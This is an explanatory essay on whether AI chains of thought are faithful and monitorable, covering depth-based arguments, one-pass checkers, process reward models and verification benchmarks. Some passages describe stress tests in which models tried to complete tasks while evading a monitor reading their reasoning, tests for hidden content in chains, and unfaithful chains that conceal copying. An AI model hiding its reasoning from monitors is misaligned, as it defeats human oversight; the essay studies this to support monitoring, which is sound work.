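Several experiments have found that a model can write invalid reasoning and still reach the right answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported in July 2026 on work by Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University. The lab replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When the lab trained a model only on correct reasoning, the model still sometimes wrote invalid steps before giving the right solution.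 In the title of *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the lab calls such text "reasonless intermediate tokens".

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is dangerous to treat the intermediate text a model writes as showing how it thinks. In *Quanta*, Kambhampati compared this text to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this account, the words help because they make a good answer more likely, and it hardly matters whether they form a valid argument.

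The depth argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without the text, so these results don't contradict it. If irrelevant text works as well as correct reasoning, the model probably wasn't storing intermediate results in the text's content. It may have been able to do the task within its forward passes, or the answer may have been long enough for its own tokens to store some of the results. The argument is also consistent with a 2024 study, also described in Quanta, in which rows of dots worked in place of a chain of thought. Dots can't store results, so a model that succeeds with them didn't need written steps for that task.

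A chain can also mix steps that affect the answer with steps that don't. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), researchers made small changes to the numbers in a step and prompted the model for its final result. If the answer stayed about the same, they classified the step as "decorative". They tested each step with the earlier steps intact and again with them altered. Testing both ways is sensible because a step that repeats a previous result may affect the answer only when that result is wrong. According to Quanta, between 30% and 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely hurt performance.

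Steps that have no effect on the answer are worrying for an auditor, but they don't make the chain useless, since some may be real checks that confirmed an earlier result. However, an auditor who reads a chain without testing how its steps affect the answer can't tell which ones led to it, and may give weight to a passage that played no part.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show how a model can learn to ignore its own steps. They trained small transformers on arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For the prompt 2 × 9 − 19, the correct step is 18 − 19 and the answer is 96. If someone changes the step to 20 − 19, a model that follows the written step answers 1, while a model that works directly from the prompt still answers 96.

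The training data determined which of these a model did. Wang and colleagues replaced a share of the numbers in the written steps with random ones. When errors were rare, the models followed the steps, apparently because one operation is simpler to learn than two. Above a certain share of errors, the steps became less useful than solving the whole problem directly from the prompt, which even a three-layer network could do, and the models learned to skip them. When the prompt contained three operations instead of two, skipping was harder and the models did it less. These are tiny models with a single written step, but the result fits the depth argument that a model is more likely to rely on its text when it can't easily solve the problem without it.

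The other findings may not fully apply to the strongest models. Researchers who spoke to Quanta agreed that results from small or open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the results of Apple's puzzle study as a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. But his objection concerns whether models can solve long problems, not whether their chains of thought show how they solve them.

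### When the model needs the text

The experiments most relevant to the depth argument use tasks that a model can do well only if it writes a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two sets of such stress tests, by Emmons and others (2025) and Deng and others (2025). The researchers looked for prompts that would let a model succeed at the task while a monitor reading the chain missed the behaviour it was looking for. The models struggled to succeed without being detected. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats such results as evidence that hard tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

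Another test replaces a reasoning chain with a paraphrase. A careful paraphrase should do little harm if the model depends on the ordinary meaning of its words, but it should destroy information that the model stores in some other way. Sheffield and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a base model on the reasoning of the finished Claude Mythos Preview and, separately, on paraphrases of that reasoning. Performance was similar. Paraphrasing without extra training can lower performance moderately, but this is weak evidence of hidden content, partly because paraphrases tend to drop expressions of doubt, which also have an ordinary meaning.

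Some tests are easier to run and look only at the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes asking a language model to rate each chain for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These ratings make it easy to notice when a new model's chains have become worse. But a made-up derivation could score well on both, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such tests as only a sanity check.

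Monitoring can fail even when a model needs the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains that monitoring works only if the chain of thought contains the relevant information in a form that the monitor can use.

### Faithful chains and monitorable chains

A chain is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable, for a given purpose and monitor, if reading it helps the monitor detect what it is checking for. If the model that copied the final row of cups from a file writes "the answer is in the file" before its 1,000 invented rows, the rows are still unfaithful, but an auditor checking for copying will find it at once. Conversely, a monitor can miss a mistake that a chain faithfully records if it fails to notice the wrong row.

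*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the two properties separately. In one study, a 14-billion-parameter model analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with identifying a flaw, and removed it while the model worked. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed randomly chosen directions. They take this as some evidence that the stated reasoning reflected a real internal process.

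They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and had it grade each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a claim that certain characters in a text would make a program write past the end of its memory, although two human experts found the claimed mechanism impossible. People could grade the analyses better than the jury, though not perfectly. Two experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well.

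A second study found the opposite combination. The researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind this behaviour, so the faithfulness of the chains remained unverified. However, a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is little evidence of the chains' value.

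Neither study proves that a fully faithful chain can be unmonitorable, or the reverse. The changes in the first study were not much larger than those from the best random direction, and the mechanism that the second study failed to find may still exist. But the studies show why a company that reports success on a test of one property shouldn't also claim the other.

Outside auditors often can't see the chain. According to Quanta, OpenAI has not published raw chains from its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, the company released a summary of the chain that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A summary can leave out doubts and abandoned attempts, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The depth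 argument applies only to the tokens the model wrote and read back, so auditors can't rely on it without access to those tokens.

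## How much work one pass can check between two written steps

A one-pass checker can verify a chain that lists every row of the cups, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, it can't verify a bare answer to a long list. Most real chains include some intermediate results and omit others, so whether one pass can check them depends on how much work they omit between written steps.

People who write out solutions often leave out steps that seem obvious to them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls these omissions "thought leaps". It defines a function V(s, t) that is true if the move from step s to step t is explicit and coherent. Two neighbouring steps have a leap between them when V is false, and the missing steps are those that would make V true for every move from one to the other. In one example, a solution applies the pigeonhole principle to a question about dice without explaining where the number 15 comes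 from. The researchers also found that models trained on solutions with steps deliberately removed were up to 28% less accurate.

Language models also leave steps out of their written reasoning, some more than others. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared the reasoning of four frontier models on mathematics problems. The models differed much more in how many steps they wrote than in how long each step was, and OpenAI's Astra wrote far fewer steps than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet. A shorter chain probably leaves more for a checker to fill in between steps, though not always, since a longer chain may repeat itself.

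What counts as explicit depends on the reader. The verifier in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) classifies "justification gaps" separately from outright errors, and a mathematician would hardly consider some of them gaps. For a one-pass checker, depth gives a more exact measure. A gap is too large if filling it takes more sequential rounds of work than the checker's layers can do.

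### A single gap as a smaller problem

Suppose a chain gives the row of cups after instruction 400 and then the row after instruction 440. The checker has both rows and the 40 instructions between them. The argument about bare answers applies here too, so checking a gap of k instructions is as hard as tracking the cups through k instructions, to within a constant number of layers.

If the gaps stay the same size as chains get longer, constant depth is enough, because merging k instructions in pairs takes about log₂ k rounds, whatever the length n of the whole list. Constant depth is also enough if the gaps grow slowly. A table that covers every sequence of log₂ n instructions has about 120^(log₂ n) rows, or n^6.9, which is polynomial. One layer of such tables merges log₂ n instructions into one, and a second layer merges log₂ n of the results, so two layers can handle gaps of (log₂ n)² instructions.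 A fixed number of layers can handle gaps of any fixed power of log n. But a constant-depth circuit can't handle gaps of √n instructions at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are equal, because it could then solve entire lists of √n instructions.

These results are of little use for judging a particular chain. For a million instructions, (log₂ n)² is about 400 and √n is 1,000. For a thousand instructions, (log₂ n)² is about 100 and √n is about 32, so the gap that is easy to check in theory is about three times as long as the one that is hard to check.

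He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, apply similar reasoning to process reward models, which score each step of a chain, often in one pass. They conclude that such a model can grade a step only if a shallow computation can derive it from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. A row of cups that follows from the previous row and one instruction meets this condition. If the chain leaves out serial work between two steps, the model would have to redo that work, and one pass doesn't have the depth for it.

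This conclusion comes from an informal discussion, not one of the paper's theorems, and it is too strict in two ways. A step may depend on any number of earlier steps, as long as the dependence is simple. For example, a TC0 circuit can check a step that adds up 500 earlier figures. More importantly, checking a step doesn't always mean redoing the work behind it. If a chain states the solution to a large system of linear equations without showing how it got there, the checker only has to substitute the values into the equations. The conclusion does hold for steps with few possible results, such as the arrangement of five cups in a row or a yes-or-no claim.

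It also matters who wrote the chain. If a model regularly gets the row right after forty instructions without writing anything in between, it can do that work in one pass, and so can a checker with the same weights. A model that writes out all its own reasoning therefore can't reliably produce correct steps that are too deep for a checker of its own size. When a step is too deep to check, the model may have guessed, a person or a deeper model may have written the chain, or the auditor may be reading a summary that leaves out most of the original chain.

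### The ceiling of a task

Most of He and colleagues' paper is about what a model can do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling(d, s) = the highest probability that C(x) = y(x), over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ.

Here x is a random input of length n and y(x) is the correct answer. The circuits use TC0 gates and may use random bits. The definition fixes d and s in advance because, at any single length, a large enough circuit could look up every answer in a table.

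The theorems rest on a short lemma that running a transformer a constant number of times is still a shallow computation. Each pass is a shallow circuit. Picking a random token is shallow too, since it only requires adding up the tokens' probabilities and comparing the totals with a random number. Chaining a constant number of these circuits keeps the total depth constant, so the accuracy of the whole procedure can't exceed the ceiling.

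He and colleagues use the lemma to prove three theorems that hold for every transformer, however it was trained. According to the Necessity theorem, if someone replaces a model's finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The model may have spent thousands of passes writing the original chain, but its answer now depends only on one pass over the question and the replacement text.

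The Depth theorem is about imitating a chain. Suppose a shallow procedure writes chains that resemble the model's, and let η be the average total variation distance between the two, which is 0 if they write the same chains equally often and 1 if they never write the same chain. Then

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η.

If shallow circuits can be right on a task at most 1/60 of the time and a model is always right, any shallow circuit's imitation of the model's chains must be at a distance of at least 59/60 from the real ones. A shallow circuit can still check the model's chains if they leave no large gaps between written steps.

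By the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, because the model itself reads the chain and answers in one pass. This doesn't show that the circuit can check the chain, since it can also read an answer from the last line of an invalid chain.

Ceilings differ greatly between tasks that look alike. The table shows the ceilings for long lists of random instructions, along with the approximate accuracy of four-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained to answer in one pass.

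| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | Trained models, 128 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn a dial with 5 positions and rearrange four cups by even moves | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Rearrange five cups by any moves | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| Rearrange five cups by even moves | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

For the dial with 60 positions, a circuit only needs to add up the turns. For five cups with any moves allowed, it can count the odd moves to rule out half of the 120 possible orders, then guess among the rest. If all the moves are even, counting doesn't help, and the circuit can do no better than guess. The even moves on five objects form a group called A5.

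For the A5 result, He and colleagues make an assumption slightly stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1. They assume that every constant-depth circuit family of polynomial size gets some list wrong at every sufficiently large length, not only at infinitely many lengths. They then prove that, for any constant c, no such family has accuracy above 1/60 + n^(−c) on long lists. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved a closely related result in 2013.

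The proof extends the trick of disguising a list with random moves. If we also add a random move at the start, the circuit's errors follow the same pattern whichever list we began with. If the circuit is right slightly more often than one time in 60, we can then find the correct row by running it on many disguised copies, translating its outputs back and counting how often each of the 60 rows comes up. The correct row is the one that makes these counts fit the circuit's pattern of errors.

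A wrong row could also fit only if some move left the pattern almost unchanged. In A5, any move except doing nothing generates all 60 moves when combined with versions of itself in which the cups are renumbered. The pattern would then be almost the same under every move, so the circuit would be right only about one time in 60, which contradicts the starting assumption. With all 120 rearrangements, the argument may reach only the 60 even moves, so the advantage from counting remains possible.

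The ceiling also depends on which lists come up. If nearly all lists contain at most three instructions that move any cups, a shallow circuit can find those instructions and merge them, so the ceiling is close to 1. Similarly, a gap of a hundred instructions may be easy to check if only a few of them move cups.

### Thirty instructions in four layers

He and colleagues tested the theorems on small transformers trained from scratch on lists of even moves. Four-layer models that wrote every row were right every time on lists of up to 128 instructions. When they replaced the chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, compared with 1.67% for guessing. Other models, trained further by reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct final answers, scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

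Accuracy closely matched the predicted 1/60, but this is weak evidence of a depth limit, because accuracy also fell to 1/60 on the 60-position dial, where the ceiling on accuracy is 1. A model that has learned to take its answer from a chain of written steps may fail without one, even on a task that another model could do in a single pass.

Models trained to work without a chain provide better evidence. The researchers trained these models to produce the correct row after every instruction, then measured how far into a list they stayed at least 90% accurate. This distance, the model's reach, was about 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. For two and four layers, it hardly changed as the lists got longer. The figure for eight layers is less certain because the comparison only goes up to lists of 128 instructions.

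A four-layer model that tracks 30 instructions must combine more than two results at a time in some layers. Applying one instruction per layer would cover only four, and merging results in pairs would cover only 16.

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured reach on A5, in their 2025 paper on log-depth transformers. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 instructions, required 95% accuracy and took the best model of each size. The results were close to the line

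d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n is the reach. Every 4.8 extra layers double the reach, from about 23 instructions with six layers to about 313 with 24.

Wider vectors helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven instructions. If these trends continued, then to reach 100 instructions, a six-layer model would need vectors of more than 800,000 numbers, while a model with vectors of 512 numbers would need about 16 layers.

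By Merrill and Sabharwal's line, eight layers should reach only about 31 instructions, but He and colleagues found that they reached 110. The two studies used different accuracy thresholds, list lengths and training, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine a model's reach. Both studies trained their models only on this task and supplied the correct row at every position, which are favourable conditions that a general-purpose checker will rarely have in training.

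### Why gaps of two defeated the models

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write every k-th row, on lists of 16 to 128 instructions. The models that wrote every row (k = 1) were always right, and all the others did no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input.

But a chain that includes every second row still grows with the input, at half the rate. The smallest gap in the experiment was two instructions, and four-layer models in the same study tracked about 30 instructions without a chain. The depth limit might explain failures on gaps of 64 or 128, but not on gaps of 2, 4, 8 or 16.

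The cause must be training. With gaps of two, each new row depends on the previous row and two instructions, giving 60³ = 216,000 combinations. On lists of 32, the models trained on about 1.5 million lists with 16 written rows each, so each combination appeared more than a hundred times on average. The models had enough examples, but the rule is hard to learn through gradual improvement. When the instructions are random, knowing only two of these three inputs doesn't help predict the result, so a model that has learned part of the rule predicts no better than one that has learned none of it.

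The models that tracked 30 instructions had an easier time learning because they received a target after every instruction. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained only on final answers learned nothing about the 60-position dial with lists of eight, even though that task requires only addition.

A process reward model could face the same difficulty. Labels that only mark steps as right or wrong give it less information than the correct row would, and it may never learn a check that its layers could perform. Any check it does learn may also work only for particular gap sizes. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects and found that they learned largely separate solutions for each list length. A checker trained on gaps of ten instructions might therefore fail on gaps of seven.

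### Checking a chain of 120 instructions

Suppose a four-layer checker has learned to use its full reach of 30 rearrangements, and a chain covers 120 instructions. To check the gap between two written rows, the checker combines the earlier row with the instructions in the gap and compares the result with the later row. The earlier row counts as one rearrangement, so the gap can contain at most 29 instructions.

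| Rows in the chain | Number of gaps | Rearrangements to combine in each | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row | 120 | 2 | Yes |
| Every 10th | 12 | 11 | Yes |
| Every 24th | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| Every 40th | 3 | 41 | No |
| Only the last | 1 | 121 | No |

The number of gaps doesn't affect the depth required, since the checker handles all of them in parallel. A chain for this checker needs at least five rows. It would need 18 rows with a reach of 8, as in the two-layer models, and two with a reach of 110.

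Real chains are less evenly spaced. Suppose the model writes the row after instructions 20, 45, 60, 100 and 120. The gaps are 20, 25, 15, 40 and 20 instructions, and the checker can verify all but the gap of 40. If the model made a mistake at instruction 80, the row after 100 is wrong, but the row after 120 may still follow correctly from the row after 100. The checker would then confirm four of the five gaps even though the answer is wrong. The largest gap therefore matters more than the average gap.

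In principle, the checker could handle the gap of 40 by working from both ends, though it would have to learn this method. It would apply the first 20 instructions to the earlier row, undo the last 20 from the later row and see whether the results match. Each half combines only 21 rearrangements, and both halves can run at the same time. The longest gap it could check this way would be 58 instructions, with perhaps one more layer needed for the comparison. This is consistent with the argument that checking is as hard as solving, because that argument ignores a constant number of layers.

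Reach is also a poor measure of how reliable the checks are. He et al. used a threshold of 90% accuracy. If the checker is right about each of five correct gaps with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, it accepts a fully correct chain only 59% of the time. To accept 99% of correct chains, it would need to be right about each gap 99.8% of the time. Accepting a wrong row should be a rarer mistake, because the checker would have to miscalculate and arrive at the same wrong row.

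Running the checker several times and taking a vote could reduce random errors on gaps it can already check, but it won't let the checker handle much larger gaps. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Let Me Think!* for a task where the model sees a network with two separate parts and must say which of two points is connected to a starting point. Assuming that TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is barely more accurate than guessing on large networks, while one long chain can solve the task. The short chains can run in parallel and a majority gate can count their votes, so the whole procedure is still a shallow circuit.

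They also analysed a simplified model in which each query reveals the neighbours of one point. If the network consists of two paths of length m, m − 1 queries are enough to find the answer, but with (m − 2)/2 or fewer, the success rate is exactly one half. A vote among procedures limited to that many queries is also right half the time. A real transformer may be able to follow several links in one pass, so its accuracy probably declines more gradually.

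### Larger models and ordinary mathematics

General-purpose models have far more layers than the small transformers, but in the available experiments they do much less in one pass. He et al. gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a version of the A5 problem written in words. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations and goes through a series of rotations. For each rotation, the prompt lists the orientation that results from each of the 60. When the models had to answer without a chain of thought, or with filler in its place, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations.

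Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, which should be enough to look up four entries in sequence. The models did just as badly on the two tasks with a ceiling of 1. He and colleagues report that they had wrongly expected a drop close to zero on those tasks. The most likely explanation is that the models had never learned to do such lookups silently.

With a full chain, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations, 29% for eight and 4% for sixteen. He et al. connect this decline to the Depth theorem, but it seems more likely that the models made mistakes or ran out of tokens. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, and the chains could be up to 2,048 tokens long, enough to name sixteen orientations many times over.

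The researchers then tested four open reasoning models on mathematics problems from MATH-500 and AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The models wrote their usual chains, then the researchers replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, leaving between 13% and 33% of answers right. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one. The drops show how much these models depend on their chains. They don't show how much accuracy any model would have to lose by answering in one pass, because nobody knows the best accuracy one pass can reach on these benchmarks.

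Partial chains helped mainly when they already contained the answer. Given the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of them. Given the first three-quarters, it solved 60%, and the correct answer already appeared for 68%.

Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. argue that restoring the order of the tokens is serial work that one pass can't do. Yet they construct two transformers that write identical chains, only one of which still answers correctly after its tokens are shuffled. The drop may therefore come from how these particular models process text.

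The sentence result shows that reading an answer is different from checking it. Shuffling a chain often makes it impossible to tell which step a sentence was supposed to follow from. The models could still find the sentence that stated the answer, so they didn't need to follow the argument.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested how much ordinary mathematics three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters could do without a chain. Kurtulush sorted problems by how many steps they need, counting the calculations in the solution for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and estimating from the number of equations for MATH, a set of competition problems. The models had to answer within 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH without a chain, and could write up to 2,048 with one.

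| Steps in the problem | GSM8K, no chain | GSM8K, chain | MATH, no chain | MATH, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

In these results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, accuracy without a chain falls steeply as the number of steps rises, while accuracy with a chain hardly changes. (The lowest GSM8K figure is one correct answer out of 14.) The study reports a similar decline on a coding benchmark, but those numbers are inconsistent because the accuracies for the separate groups average about 16% without a chain, while the overall score is 62.2%.

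Memorised answers don't explain the gap between answering with and without a chain. When Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers, the benefit of a chain was still about 60 to 65 points for all three models. But problems with more steps are often harder in other ways. The longer answers also gave the models more total computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the study can't separate this from the effect of writing down intermediate results.

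The depth theorems don't predict failures on problems this short. Kurtulush calculated that Chen and colleagues' bound would apply to the smallest of the Qwen models only for prompts of about 10^(10^34) tokens. The study also labels GSM8K and MATH as P-complete, but complexity classes describe how problems scale as their size grows without limit, and GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. The table is better read as a measure of what one trained model can do when it writes almost nothing.

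If a solution skips four to six calculations and the checker has to work out the result in one pass, a model like this one would get it right only about one time in five. It might do better at judging a proposed result, because it could notice that a number is far too large or has the wrong last digit, but neither study tested this.

A checker may also accept a solution with a missing step without trying to work out that step. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions to GSM8K problems and asked four models, with 2 to 26 billion parameters, whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions, and the largest accepted 95%. They may have worked out the missing step correctly, since the answers did follow and the models weren't asked whether every step was there. They may also have accepted almost anything,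 as one model replied "VALID" to 148 of 150 solutions. Madiraju notes that distinguishing these explanations would require testing the models on solutions with known errors, such as wrong arithmetic.

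## Whether trained models make the checks they could make

Small language models fail some checks that a transformer could easily make in one pass. One such check is spotting the mistake in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." There are only 100 pairs of single-digit numbers, so a circuit of depth three can store all the correct sums in a table. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge solutions like this one. A model got credit only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted a corrected version. The best model did both 41% of the time and the worst 3%, although all four gave the right sum every time when asked to complete the equation themselves.

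Depth can't explain this failure, because the problem has a fixed size. With some setting of the weights, the model would check correctly, but training didn't produce that setting. To attribute a failed check to depth, one would have to show that the check needs more sequential rounds than the layers provide, and that models still fail after being trained on that check.

### Right arithmetic, wrong verdict

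*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a model that often failed at an even simpler check. The 30-billion-parameter model was trained on worked solutions to puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. The solutions try out possibilities line by line and end each line with a verdict such as "keep" or "drop". The model got the arithmetic right on 97% to 100% of lines but the verdict right on only 16% to 57%. On one line that required a product ending in 4, it wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4 and then wrote that nothing matched.

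That verdict only requires comparing two digits on the same line. According to Patel, the model learned verdicts as stock phrases that end a line, whatever the numbers before them. Ordinary transformers did just as badly on the puzzles after the same training, so the cause is probably not that few of this model's layers use attention.

Models can also fail at very short chains of lookups. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could combine statements that two things are equivalent. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 58% of the time with two links and about 85% of the time with three, even though it has far more than three layers. Gemini 3 Flash, also without reasoning, was wrong only about 22% of the time even on the largest problems, which suggests that training accounts for much of the difference.

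### Finding the first wrong step

Real solutions contain more varied mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. A checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none, and anything after the first error doesn't affect its score. One solution, for example, includes the equation cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign.

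Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors. They hesitated over the harder problems even though they only had to check solutions, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference answers. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five experts agreed on it. About 30% of solutions were dropped under this rule, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of those that are hardest to judge.

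If a checker finds the first error in a share a of the faulty solutions and accepts a share b of the correct ones, its score is

2ab / (a + b).

A checker that accepts everything therefore scores zero. The table gives some 2024 scores as percentages. Process reward models rate every step in one pass over the solution, while prompted models can write a review before they answer.

| Checker | Type | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Hardest olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
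|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Prompted | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted, reasoning | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted, reasoning | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The reasoning models did best, but the first three rows are more informative about depth. The models in those rows come from the same family and are the same size, so a single pass through each should have about the same depth. Zheng and colleagues made the second model by training the third on steps that people had marked as right or wrong. This raised the average score from 19.9 to 56.5, even though the third model could write a review and take a majority vote over eight attempts. On the hardest problems, the second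 model scored more than twice as high as Skywork's model.

The labels used in training probably explain some of these differences. Human labels are expensive, so developers often judge a step by how frequently a model reaches the right answer after it. But among the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers, 51.8% contained an error, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K. Labels based on answers will often mark such errors as good steps.

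*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark, a new training method beat ordinary step-by-step supervision by 9.2% in a matched comparison. An older model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, was still the strongest overall because it was trained on far more labelled steps. A model trained on automatically generated labels scored very low.

### Errors in olympiad proofs

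Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a harder test from recent olympiad problems, most of which call for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. Scores for finding the first error fell sharply from the older benchmark to the new one:

| Checker | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
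|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored highest on the new test, with 69.7, followed by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, with 60.6. Both wrote long reasoning before giving a verdict. Among the models that didn't, the best process reward model beat general models of similar size, so a one-pass checker isn't necessarily worse than one that writes a short review.

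The best process reward model does poorly at picking the right step out of about nine, but it is still well above chance, since guessing would score only about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the process reward models as worse than random guessing, but they put guessing at 50, which is the score for guessing between two options.

The weaker checkers mostly failed by accepting almost every step. An open model with 36 billion parameters accepted a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The model also accepted a proof by cases that left out a case. These failures may not be caused by limited depth, since noticing a missing case can be as simple as comparing the listed cases with the possible ones.

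Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking was easier than solving. They compared the share of steps a model got right when writing with the share it judged correctly when checking, and the second was nearly always higher. This is a low bar, because a checker that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the writer. A model passes the test if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

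### A sum that arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked inside their four small models to find out why the models accepted "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The models did much better on "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and judged between 60% and 99% of such cases correctly. The two written results disagree in this version, so a model can detect the mistake by comparing them, without doing the addition.

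Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison and called them consistency heads. They are in the lower to middle layers; in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the six heads tested are in layers 12 and 13. When both results are 16, these heads detect a match, and the model tends to accept the solution. When the researchers replaced the heads' attention patterns with those from a solution whose two results disagreed, the model became far more likely to reject the consistent error.

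The correct sum appears later in the network, too late for the comparison in layers 12 and 13 to use it. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a layer's vectors. In most of the models, the probes could recover the correct sum only from the higher layers. When the researchers added the vector holding the sum from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B to layer 1 at the next digit, accuracy rose by about 81 percentage points.

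The order of the layers therefore explains quite well how these models miss the error, but it isn't a limit of the architecture. A differently trained model could compare the sum with the written result in the six layers after layer 22, or do the addition earlier. Probes could partly read the sum in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which also caught the largest share of the consistent errors (41%). The experiment with layer 22 also gave the model extra depth, because layer 22's output went through almost the whole network again. It therefore shows that the comparison works once the sum is available, but not that the remaining six layers would have been enough.

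A simpler argument also suggests that one pass is enough. The Qwen models read numbers one digit at a time. After "5 + 8 = 1", the model predicts a 3, but the text continues with a 6. A program that compares each token with the model's prediction, as in the test of whether a model would have written a text, would catch all of these errors in a single pass. The model's output contains the information, but the model doesn't use it when asked whether the solution is valid.

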